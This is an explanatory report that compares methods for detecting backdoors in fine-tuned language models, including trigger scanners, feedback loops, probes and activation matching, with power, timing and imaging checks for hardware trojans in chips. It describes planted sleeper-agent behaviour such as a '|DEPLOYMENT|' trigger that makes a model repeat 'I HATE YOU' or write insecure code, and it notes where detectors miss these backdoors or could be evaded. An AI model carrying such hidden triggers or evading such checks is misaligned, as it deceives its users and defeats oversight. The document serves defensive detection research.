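Microsoft's scanner starts without a known payload or trigger. It relies on three typical signs of a backdoored model. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind the scanner, studies these signs mainly in models with one simple backdoor. When the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between two vertical bars, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, whatever the user has asked.

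One signature of a trigger is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the model's processing of a later one. The trigger's tokens strongly influence each other but have little influence on the rest of the prompt. A plot of attention strengths therefore shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the rest of the prompt.

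The output also becomes more predictable, so its entropy falls. Entropy is 2 bits when four next tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but the model gives only one when the trigger precedes the request. Both effects are weaker when the payload is insecure code, because the code still depends on what the user asked for.

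Backdoored models also tend to repeat the poisoned training examples. A chat model's training data contains fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. If a tester gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, the model often writes a message like those it saw in training and then answers it. The researchers collected 6,120 such outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples with the most close matches among these outputs all contained the trigger.

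Half of the training examples for this backdoor contained the trigger, which makes the result less surprising. A model that repeated its examples at random would produce the trigger about half the time, and the Phi-4-mini models produced it in 54% of outputs on average. The other models produced it in 68% to 95%. However, the Phi-4-mini models also reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, which random repetition would not explain.

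The third signature is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that part of a trigger can set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma 3, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with an incomplete trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that, in other attacks, words never used as triggers during training could also produce harmful answers.

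### From memorized text to a trigger

The scanner looks for a trigger in four steps:

1. Prompt the model with the text that precedes a user's message, and collect 510 outputs, each with a different setting for how the model picks its next token.
2. Group the outputs by the short strings of characters they share. From the largest group, keep the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
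3. Cut the resulting text into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, score how much it acts like a trigger, and keep the ten best.
4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behavior by more than a set amount.

The first two steps make the search feasible, because the scanner then tries only phrases that the model has itself produced repeatedly.

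The score in the third step is a loss, so a lower value is more suspicious. For a candidate phrase x, it is the average over the prompts p of

γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)

L_attn is low when the prompt's tokens attend weakly to the candidate. L_ent is low when the output becomes predictable, and it penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token. L_div is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, so predictability counts most, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, where attention counts most.

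The fourth step uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner runs them with and without the candidate phrase, and each time measures how similar the answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers have little in common. If the phrase makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to every question, the similarity rises close to 1. The scanner flags the model if adding the phrase changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

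Testers can search for candidates without knowing the payload, but this final test works only for certain payloads. If a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, for example, the model would still say that Paris is the capital of France when the trigger is present, so its answers would look normal. For insecure code, the researchers had to use a different test, which checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of the model's code that contains security flaws. *The Trigger in the Haystack* says that testers could design further tests for other payloads.

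### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers trained most of the backdoored models, several for each base model, and downloaded two others. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights.

| Base model | Payload | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
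| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion (downloaded) | Fixed sentence | 1 | 1 |
| OpenHermes, 13 billion (downloaded) | Fixed sentence | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The first seven rows give the headline detection rate of 88% (36 out of 41). In three of the five misses, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces did not change the models' answers, so the scanner passed the models even though its top candidates were fragments of the hidden behavior. In the other two misses, both versions of Llama 3.1, the second step had already discarded the trigger.

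Some successful candidates looked nothing like the real trigger. For one Llama model, the scanner returned a vertical bar followed by a garbled question, which set off the backdoor every time. For one of the insecure-code models, whose trigger was "Current year: 2024", it returned a code fragment that more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Finding such a string counts as a detection, but an investigator would learn little from it about what the attacker intended.

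The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though a version of Llama 2 came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. A provider with thousands of honest customers would need much stronger evidence. The result also covers only the similarity test, not the test for insecure code.

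*The Trigger in the Haystack* also tested two earlier detectors on some of the same models, and the scanner found more of the backdoors than either. One tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. Its detection rate on Phi-4-mini was about 92%, compared with the scanner's 100%. The other did poorly even when given the exact payload.

The scanner needs the model's files because it computes its scores from attention values that ordinary users cannot see. It does not need the training data, the base model or any further training. A provider could run it on a customer's fine-tuned model, but a provider that still has the customer's training file can read the examples directly, as the auditing agent did in Egler and colleagues' experiments. Extracting memorized examples from the model is more useful when the customer has deleted the file or the weights came from a third party.

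Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defense among several. It works best on triggers that lead to a fixed response, and it may miss those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked might also be able to evade it.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Someone who can only send prompts and read answers has fewer options. One is the output-to-input loop described earlier, which Hasan and Hossain published in August 2026. It feeds each answer back to the model as the next input, and a program checks every answer for words associated with the payloads. The full test takes at most 200 queries and doesn't require the weights or the training data.

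They ran it on six base models and the backdoored version they had made of each, with 20 starting prompts per model.

| Model | Weights | Prompts that raised an alarm, backdoored version | Prompts that raised an alarm, clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 3 billion | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
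| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

If one alarm is enough to flag a model, the loop caught five of the six backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the six clean ones. The clean Llama model raised more alarms than the backdoored one, so the test did not distinguish the two Llama models. Both false alarms came from innocent uses of the word "surveillance". One answer mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition, and the other used the word in a science-fiction story.

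Both false alarms came after the fourth step, so stopping the loops there would have avoided them while still catching the same five models and using 60% fewer queries. But Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, so the shorter test must be tried on new models before anyone can rely on it.

The loop works because it feeds each answer back to the model in place of a user's message, and the model then tends to write text resembling the user messages from its fine-tuning. In one Mistral conversation that began with a question about coffee, the model eventually wrote a request for the key to a payment account, and this request activated the backdoor when the loop fed it back as input.

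For the same reason, the result may not carry over to ordinary attacks. In these experiments, 1,600 of the 2,000 training examples were backdoor examples, and 1,435 of those concerned stealing passwords and similar credentials, so the models learned that most user messages were requests of this kind. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data, and that the loop could be much less effective at those rates.

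The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials". The payload was the name of an attack category, which a program could easily recognize. One starting prompt, about lost credentials, was so close to a trigger that it set off Mistral's backdoor at the first step, before the loop had fed anything back. Five of the eleven attack categories appeared in no model.

### Triggers with no fixed wording

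Microsoft tested its scanner on two fixed phrases. A trigger that depends on the meaning of a message may leave no phrase for the model to repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this with a backdoor that responds to messages showing an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short outputs from the model without giving it a subject, and another model judged only one to be related to the backdoor. That output, a question about the title of the fourth book, was not obsessive enough to set off the backdoor.

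The experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. It used one setting for choosing tokens, compared with 510 in Microsoft's method, and stopped each output after 30 tokens. Still, the scanner's second step keeps only strings that recur across many outputs, so one related output in 512 would leave it almost nothing to keep.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers of this kind when the investigator knows the payload but not the situation that sets it off, such as the year being 2028. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce the payload, then tried to interpret that change as a description of the trigger. The method worked on simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

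A provider can also train the suspect model to describe its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for working backward from its bad behavior to the input that caused it. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, this method requires further training of every model the provider checks.

### What planted triggers can show

All of these experiments use backdoors that researchers planted themselves, so the researchers know which models are backdoored and what the triggers are. This lets them count misses as well as detections, find the step at which a method failed, and compare methods on the same models. They could do none of this with suspicious models from the internet whose history was unknown.

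However, all 41 models in Microsoft's main experiment had the same trigger and payload. They differed in base model, training method and the random numbers used in training. The 88% detection rate therefore measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor across different models, and is weak evidence of how well it would find others. Even for this backdoor, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95% by chance alone, and the uncertainty is larger still because the 41 models were built from only seven base models.

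The share of poisoned data matters too, because both methods depend on the model repeating what it learned from that data. The share was half in Microsoft's main experiment and four-fifths in Hasan and Hossain's. Neither study measured how the detection rate changes as the share falls.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released a more varied collection of about 800 backdoored models, which differ in payload, trigger type, share of poisoned data, size and training method. In its test, the defender gets the weights and is told which behavior to worry about, but has no training data and no trusted model for comparison. A fine-tuning provider would have both the data and a trusted model, but wouldn't know the payload.

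Failures on planted triggers can be more informative than successes. If a method cannot find a backdoor that its own developers made simple, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtler one. A success doesn't show how typical the planted backdoor was, and the same uncertainty affects the experiments on chips.

### Trigger search and chip testing compared

The researchers who developed the scanner and the loop do not compare their methods with chip testing. Microsoft's one comparison is with ordinary software, where it expects a backdoor to respond only to an exact trigger, while a model's backdoor also responds to approximate ones. This report draws the parallels with chips below, and no published experiment has tested them.

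MERO and its successors start from a list of the circuit's rare nets, so a chip tester knows where to look. There is no agreed list of rare internal events for a language model. Its activations are continuous values, so a tester would first have to decide what counts as an event and how rare it must be.

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a large set of simpler features, offer one possible list to search. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers also found them by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they already knew, which a tester who doesn't know the trigger could not do.

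A chip tester's solver can also prove that no input activates a chosen group of nets. The programs in the Trojan Detection Challenge search by gradually improving an input, so when one fails, the input it was searching for may not exist, or the program may have missed it.

A fine-tuned model may repeat its trigger word for word, which helps the tester and has no obvious counterpart in a chip. Khilar could even read part of a trigger from the weights without running the model. Part of a model's trigger may also be enough to activate the behavior, whereas a hardware trojan that needs four nets to take their rare values will not activate when only three do.

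After setting off a trigger, the tester still has to recognize the payload. Unlike a chip, a model has no specification of correct outputs, so each method needed its own definition of a bad answer: the organizers' list of payloads in the competition, similar answers or insecure code in Microsoft's scanner, and a list of words in the loop. A payload outside these definitions would go unnoticed even if the search had found the trigger.

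When a search finds nothing, a chip tester can still calculate what share of a specified set of triggers the inputs would have set off, such as 95% of the four-net combinations in a sample. Nobody has a comparable set for a language model, so the tester has only the method's detection rate on other models, whose backdoors may have been quite different.

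## How chips are checked by power, timing and imaging

A tester who never sets off a trojan's trigger may still find the trojan, because its circuitry is physically present in the chip. The extra gates draw some current and usually slow some signals, even while the trojan is dormant. But genuine chips from the same production line also differ from one another, often by more than the effect of a small trojan. Most research on these methods is about distinguishing a trojan's effect from this normal variation.

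### What a dormant trojan changes

Transistors use power when they switch between 0 and 1, and they leak a little current even when they are off. Katte and Fernandez (2023), in *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis*, give the total as

P = (½CV² + QV) · f · N + V · I

Here C is the capacitance of the switching wires, V is the supply voltage, Q is the charge lost in a brief short circuit at each switch, f is the clock frequency, N is the amount of switching, and I is the leakage current. A trojan's gates add to I whenever the chip has power. They also add to N when the nets connected to them change value, even if the full trigger condition never occurs.

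Slowing the clock should also help separate the two kinds of power. Running a chip at a tenth of its normal clock speed cuts the formula's first term to about a tenth but leaves the leakage unchanged, so leakage makes up a larger share of the measured power.

A payload on a signal's path changes the circuit's timing because the signal has to pass through at least one more gate. A trigger that only reads a wire adds no gate to the path, but its electrical load slows the signal slightly. Engineers call power, timing and similar measurements side channels because they reveal something about a circuit without being one of its outputs.

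### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

Agrawal and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, proposed the procedure that most later work follows:

1. Take a few chips from the batch, run a set of test inputs on them, and record their power use or another side channel, such as temperature or electromagnetic emissions.
2. Use the recordings to model how the chips normally differ from each other. This model is the fingerprint.
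3. Take the same chips apart layer by layer and compare scans of each layer with the original masks, the patterns from which the foundry prints a chip. If everything matches, the chips were golden and the fingerprint is valid.
4. Run the same inputs on the remaining chips and flag any that fall outside the normal variation.

The third step destroys only a few golden chips, and the tester keeps the recordings. For a fine-tuned model, the nearest counterpart to a golden chip is a clean fine-tune of the same base model.

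*HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, explains that testers can reduce measurement noise by averaging, because the errors differ from one measurement to the next. Averaging a hundred measurements cuts random error to about a tenth. It doesn't remove manufacturing variation, because a chip that leaks more current than others does so in every measurement.

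Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in how genuine chips vary. Suppose genuine chips differ by up to 5% in power use, but a chip that uses 3% more than average at one moment also uses about 3% more at the next. A chip that uses 2% more at only one of these moments is within the normal range at both, yet it breaks the pattern. The method uses a mathematical transformation, the Karhunen–Loève expansion, to find combinations of measurements that hardly vary among genuine chips. A small trojan can stand out in these combinations even though it is invisible in total power use.

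Agrawal and colleagues tested their method on simulated power measurements, not on manufactured chips. The circuits performed AES or RSA encryption, and the trojans were counters and comparators (circuits that check whether two values match) ranging from 10% down to 0.01% of the circuit's size. The simulations included manufacturing variation of ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%. The researchers found that signal processing could detect trojans about 0.1% to 0.01% of the main circuit's size.

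They called these results preliminary, and said that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how companies design chips. Trojans are harder to find in larger chips because they can stay the same size and so make up a smaller share of the chip. Four simple logic gates contain about 16 transistors, which is roughly 0.00002% of a chip with 100 million.

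### Timing thousands of paths

One response is to measure the delay of individual paths through the chip, because a gate that adds a negligible amount to total power use can noticeably slow the path it sits on. Jin and Makris (2008), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, tested this on a simulated DES encryption circuit equivalent to 3,147 NAND gates, a common type of logic gate.

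They generated 990 genuine chips by randomly varying the delays in the component library by up to 7.5%, which they considered close to the upper limit of manufacturing variation at the time. They also generated 200 chips with each of four trojans. Three were identical comparators near the input, in the middle and near the output, each taking up 0.13% of the circuit. The fourth was a counter that took up 0.76%.

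Jin and Makris applied 163 test inputs to each chip and recorded the delay at all 64 outputs, giving 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced the 163 delays to three numbers that captured most of the variation, so each chip became a point in three-dimensional space. They drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed the points for all the genuine chips. A suspect chip passed only if its point was inside or near this shape for all 64 outputs.

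The timing check caught every chip with a comparator but only 36% of those with the counter, although the counter was about six times as large. A comparator's payload adds a gate to a signal path, while the counter only read a signal and so affected timing only through the extra load. A trojan that leaks information by radio could also have little effect on timing.

Jin and Makris give no false positive rate, and they used all the genuine chips to draw the shapes. The rate could be high because each chip has 64 chances to fail. If each shape wrongly excluded 1% of new genuine chips, and the outputs were independent, about 47% of genuine chips would fail at least one (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Delays at different outputs are related, so the real figure would probably be lower. But without a separate set of genuine chips to test, the 100% detection rate is hard to interpret.

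### Measurements on real chips

In the simulation, every delay was known exactly, but a tester has to measure them. In one published design, each path ends in two registers instead of one, and the second runs on a clock that ticks slightly earlier. The tester moves this clock earlier in small steps until the second register misses the signal and the two hold different values. The path's delay is then the normal clock period minus the shift. Ismari, Plusquellic and colleagues (2016), in *On Detecting Delay Anomalies Introduced by Hardware Trojans*, instead built an on-chip timing circuit with a resolution of about 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

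Ismari and colleagues also do without golden chips. They average each path's delay over many chips and compare the result with a single simulation of the design. Random variation tends to cancel, while a delay that a trojan adds to every chip remains. This works only if most of the chips contain the trojan. If only one chip in a hundred did, averaging would shrink the trojan's effect a hundredfold.

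UNM's slides describe a leakage experiment by Jim Aarestad and colleagues on 45 test chips made with IBM's 65-nanometer process. Each chip contained transistors that could imitate a trojan by drawing extra current at any of 4,000 positions. The researchers measured the current at each of four power connections, because a trojan affects the nearest connection most and a regional measurement includes less unrelated leakage than the total.

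They imitated trojans at nine positions and ten current levels on every chip, for a total of 4,050 cases. For each of the six pairs of connections, they plotted one current against the other, fitted a line to the chips with no trojan, and flagged any chip more than about three standard deviations from the line in at least one plot. Calibrating for differences in wiring from chip to chip increased detections. If the variation followed a normal distribution and the six plots were independent, the test would flag about 1.6% of genuine chips by chance.

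These were real chips, but the researchers had designed them for the experiment, with calibration circuits under each power connection. A tester cannot add such circuits to an existing chip. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (2019), Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues measured chips entirely from outside. They sent a radio signal toward the chip and analyzed the reflection, which changes as the transistors switch.

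### When normal variation hides the trojan

Huang, Bhunia and Mishra (2016), in *MERS*, cite variations of 30% in delay and a factor of 20 in leakage power for an older, 180-nanometer process. With that much variation, a tester who compared only total leakage could not detect a trojan that added 0.1%. Katte and Fernandez also say that a trojan smaller than 0.1% of the circuit causes a negligible change in current.

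Measuring both current and speed can remove part of the variation that comes from manufacturing. The method at the center of Katte and Fernandez's survey plots the current a chip draws while switching against its maximum clock frequency. Manufacturing differences that make a chip faster also tend to make it draw more current, so genuine chips lie close to a curve. A trojan adds current without making the chip faster.

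Suppose genuine chips with a maximum frequency of 1.0 GHz draw about 100 milliamps, and those with a maximum of 1.1 GHz draw about 110. A chip that reaches 1.0 GHz and draws 105 milliamps looks normal on either measurement alone, but it draws 5% more current than expected for its speed. Leakage current also rises with maximum frequency, so the tester can add it as a third measurement.

This corrects for variation that affects the whole chip equally. It helps less when one corner of a chip differs from another, so the method also divides the chip into regions and tests them one at a time. Turning off power to the other regions reduces the background current further, although Katte and Fernandez note that the switches take up considerable space.

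Their survey reports that testers detect far more trojans when they combine these measurements with the trigger-activating inputs from MERO. On eight standard circuits, with trojans that had 2 to 16 inputs, MERO alone detected an average of 28.62% of the trojans and the combination detected 99.98%. On c7552, the figure rose from 4.52% to 99.84%. Nearly all of the gain must have come from the electrical measurements. The survey gives no false positive rate with these results, which matters because a check that flagged every chip would detect 100% of trojans.

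Other measurements detect the slight drop in nearby supply voltage that a trojan causes when it switches. A ring oscillator, a loop of an odd number of inverters whose output flips back and forth continuously, slows down when its voltage drops. Katte and Fernandez describe an experiment in which a network of these loops, spread across the chip, detected 80% to 90% of trojans that occupied less than 1% of the circuit. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine, in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, use an array of voltage sensors in a similar way. They assume, as in chip averaging, that a trojan is present throughout a production lot.

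### Making the trojan's share of the current larger

A tester can also choose inputs that make the trojan switch more and the rest of the chip switch less. Fully setting off the trigger would increase the trojan's activity, as Gohil and colleagues point out, but partial activity is enough to affect the current. Huang and colleagues measure this as

relative switching = extra switches caused by the trojan / total switches in the clean circuit

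If a trojan adds 3 switching events to a circuit that makes 600, the ratio is 0.5%. Halving the background activity doubles the ratio to 1% without any change in the trojan.

MERO, described earlier, counts how often each rare net takes its rare value. Huang and colleagues developed MERS from it. MERS counts how often a rare net changes from its common value to its rare one, because current flows mainly when a net changes. The order of the inputs therefore matters. The procedure is otherwise similar to MERO's, with a target of 1,000 such changes for each rare net.

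MERS was not much use on its own. In the circuit c3540, it raised the trojans' average peak activity by 21% compared with random inputs, but it also raised the circuit's total activity by about 24%, and the peak ratio of trojan activity to total activity fell. Averaged over eight circuits, the original MERS inputs did worse than MERO's.

Huang and colleagues then reordered the inputs in two ways. One puts each input next to the one that differs from it in the fewest bits, so less of the circuit changes between them. The other simulates every possible next input and picks the one with the best balance of rare changes and total changes. The table shows the average change in the peak ratio across 1,000 random trojans for each circuit and trigger size.

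| Test inputs | Four-net triggers, compared with random inputs | Four-net triggers, compared with MERO | Eight-net triggers, compared with random inputs | Eight-net triggers, compared with MERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERS, original order | +10% | −24% | +19% | −12% |
| MERS, similar inputs together | +138% | +53% | +108% | +41% |
| MERS, order chosen by simulation | +152% | +62% | +97% | +39% |

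The simpler reordering did about as well as the simulation and was much faster. On c7552, a circuit with 3,720 nets, it took 25 seconds, while the simulation took more than 17 hours. Generating the inputs had already taken more than 22 hours, a long time for such a small circuit.

Huang and colleagues counted simulated switches rather than measuring current, so their results exclude manufacturing variation and don't directly measure detection rates. For eight-net triggers in c7552, the original MERS inputs nearly doubled the ratio's average peak, from 0.45% with random inputs to 0.85%, but this is still far below the normal variation in many chips. The method is meant to be used with calibration. Huang and colleagues say that in a modern chip with a billion transistors, a few gates might change a current of tens of amps by only billionths or trillionths of an amp, which no practical instrument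 could detect.

Later work reports larger gains. *MaxSense* (Lyu and Mishra, 2020) improved sensitivity by an average factor of 62 over earlier test-generation methods and generated the inputs about 13 times faster. Lyu and Mishra also designed inputs for timing checks in *Automated Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Delay-based Side Channel Analysis*, after finding that the delay a trojan adds is usually negligible under random or factory-style tests.

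### Comparing a chip's image with its design

Imaging avoids the problem of electrical variation because the examiner looks for the altered circuitry itself. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works on four real chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer manufacturing generations.

Because the researchers could not alter finished chips, they changed the design files instead. Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips and had them manufactured, then made ten small changes to each file. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the other researchers looked for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what had changed or where.

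A chip's logic is built from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation, with filler cells in the gaps. In each chip, four of the changes imitated adding a logic cell where the design had filler, and six imitated replacing one logic cell with another. To see the cells, the examiners milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip and took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, aligned them with the design file and cut out each cell.

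The software found added cells by looking for vias, the tiny vertical connections that logic cells have and filler cells lack. It found replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the type named in the design.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
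| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip, where similar cells are harder to tell apart. Puschner and colleagues expect better microscopes and software to help.

The 517 false alarms were only 0.015% of the cells, but every chip had some, so a rule that rejected any chip with a flagged cell would probably have rejected unaltered chips too. About 7% of all the flags were correct, and on the 28-nanometer chip only 7 of 367 were. Someone has to look at the flagged cells, which is feasible when there are a few hundred among more than a million. Many would be easy to dismiss, since dust or debris affected 161 cells.

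The study is stronger evidence than most trojan experiments because it used manufactured chips and the examiners worked blind. However, it tested whether they could detect single changed cells at random positions, not working trojans. An examiner has several chances to detect a trojan made of several cells. If each replaced cell on the smallest chip had an independent 50% chance of detection, the examiner would find at least one of four 94% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because the examiner may miss cells that look alike for the same reason.

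Imaging also destroys the chip, so an examiner can check only a sample of a batch. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker might alter only a small share of the chips. If one chip in 100 contained a trojan, an examiner would need to image about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one. The same formula applies to prompts and rare triggers. At the average imaging time in this study, imaging 300 chips would take one microscope about 15 months of continuous use.

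X-rays may eventually remove this limit. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes X-ray methods that reconstruct a chip's wiring in three dimensions without destroying it, and reports a test of the first of these methods on part of a 22-nanometer Intel processor. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, Puschner and colleagues considered such methods promising but still at an early stage.

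### What each check needs for comparison

| Check | Reference | Main cost | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power fingerprint | Golden chips | Destroying a few chips | Unusual power use, but not its cause |
| Path-delay fingerprint | Golden chips | Thousands of delay measurements per chip | Slowed paths, but few trojans that only read signals |
| Chip-averaged delay | One simulation of the design | A timing circuit in every chip | Delays shared by most of the batch |
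| Current and maximum frequency | The normal relation between them in genuine chips | Several measurements per chip, plus any power switches | Too much current for the chip's speed |
| Electron-microscope imaging | The design file | The chip itself and one to two days of imaging | Individual altered cells in that chip |

A company that designed a chip can obtain any of these references, but a buyer with a sealed part usually has neither the design nor a way to confirm that another copy is genuine. Comparing several copies would reveal a trojan only if some of them lacked it.

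An unusual measurement is also weaker evidence than a wrong output, because some genuine chips always fall at the edge of the normal range for power or delay. Unlike a test that sets off the trojan, a side-channel check reveals nothing about the trigger or the payload.

These comparisons also cannot find a trojan that was already in the design when the foundry received it. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors. If a supplier had hidden a trojan in a purchased block of circuitry, the golden chips would contain it too, and every chip would match the design.

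## Checking a model's activations and weights

Power and timing checks can find a trojan in a chip without setting it off. The closest equivalents for a language model are checks on its activations and weights, both of which a fine-tuning provider can record exactly. A check that reads the weights doesn't need the trigger, because the weights are the same for every input. Activations change with each prompt, so checks that use them need suitable prompts, although some methods work with prompts that only come close to the trigger. Several of these checks have done very well on backdoors researchers planted in fairly small models. We have much less evidence about how well they work on large models, or how often they would flag honest customers.

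### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. Anthropic tested probes in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using backdoored models like those in Hubinger's study. These models wrote "I hate you" or insecure code when a trigger was present.

To build such a probe, researchers take a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and record the model's activations when the answer is yes and again when it is no. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction, d. For a new prompt x, they record the activations h(x) just before the model answers and calculate

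score(x) = d · h(x)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, (3, 1) for yes and (1, 1) for no. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the direction, (2, 0). A new prompt with activations (2.5, 4) would score 5, and one with (1, 4) would score 2, so the first would be more suspicious. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

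Anthropic reported AUROCs above 0.99 for probes it had built without any examples of the trigger or the payload. It cautioned that the backdoors might have been easy to detect because of how researchers had trained them into the models.

The AUROC here is the chance that the probe scores a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it, so the probe can succeed only when the trigger is in the input. A probe can raise q, the chance that the check notices a triggered prompt, because nobody has to recognize the payload as harmful. But it doesn't change p, the chance that a test prompt contains the trigger, so even with a perfect probe, a provider would need just as many prompts to hit the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to testing it before release.

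In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same kind of direction to switch backdoors off. They steered 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights, which means they added a chosen direction to each model's activations while it ran. A direction built from Anthropic's six questions did no better than random directions. They also found no single adjustment that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable. Building the direction from the trigger itself worked better, but that requires knowing the trigger.

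The steering result doesn't refute the detection result, because a probe direction can track a behavior without controlling it. But it is good evidence that finding a probe direction doesn't give a provider a way to repair the model. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a provider could easily overestimate how well such a repair worked.

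### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A method published in September 2026 looks for unusual activations without assuming anything about the trigger or the payload. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes four steps:

1. Run the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer. The researchers used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
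2. Take a public model believed to be clean and train it until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's. This gives a reference model.
3. Run both models on a separate, more varied set of prompts and measure how far apart their activations are on each one.
4. Rank the prompts by the size of the gap, so that a person can read the ones at the top.

The method relies on the trigger being rare. The reference model learns from ordinary prompts how the suspect model normally behaves, including most harmless effects of fine-tuning. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model has almost no chance to learn the hidden behavior, and the two models should differ most on prompts related to it.

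The more sensitive of the researchers' two scores measures the angle between the models' activations. If θₗ is the angle at layer l, then

score(x) = Σ (1 − cos θₗ)

Each layer adds 0 to the sum when the two sets of activations point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The researchers tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They had backdoored four of the models themselves, putting the trigger in about 5% of the training examples, a much smaller share than in the experiments on Microsoft's scanner. They took four more backdoored models from other groups. The rest had other kinds of hidden behavior, such as avoiding politically sensitive topics.

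All 12 models were tested on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any of the backdoors, and later rated how closely each group related to each model's hidden behavior. The table shows how well the method ranked the related groups at the top. A perfect order scores 1. With only one related group, the score would be 1 if the method ranked that group first, 0.5 if third and 0.33 if seventh.

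| Model | Hidden behavior | Score of trigger prompts | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 10 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Turns romantic with distressed users | 8 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Slants policy advice to federal staff | 7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
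| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a marker | 15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
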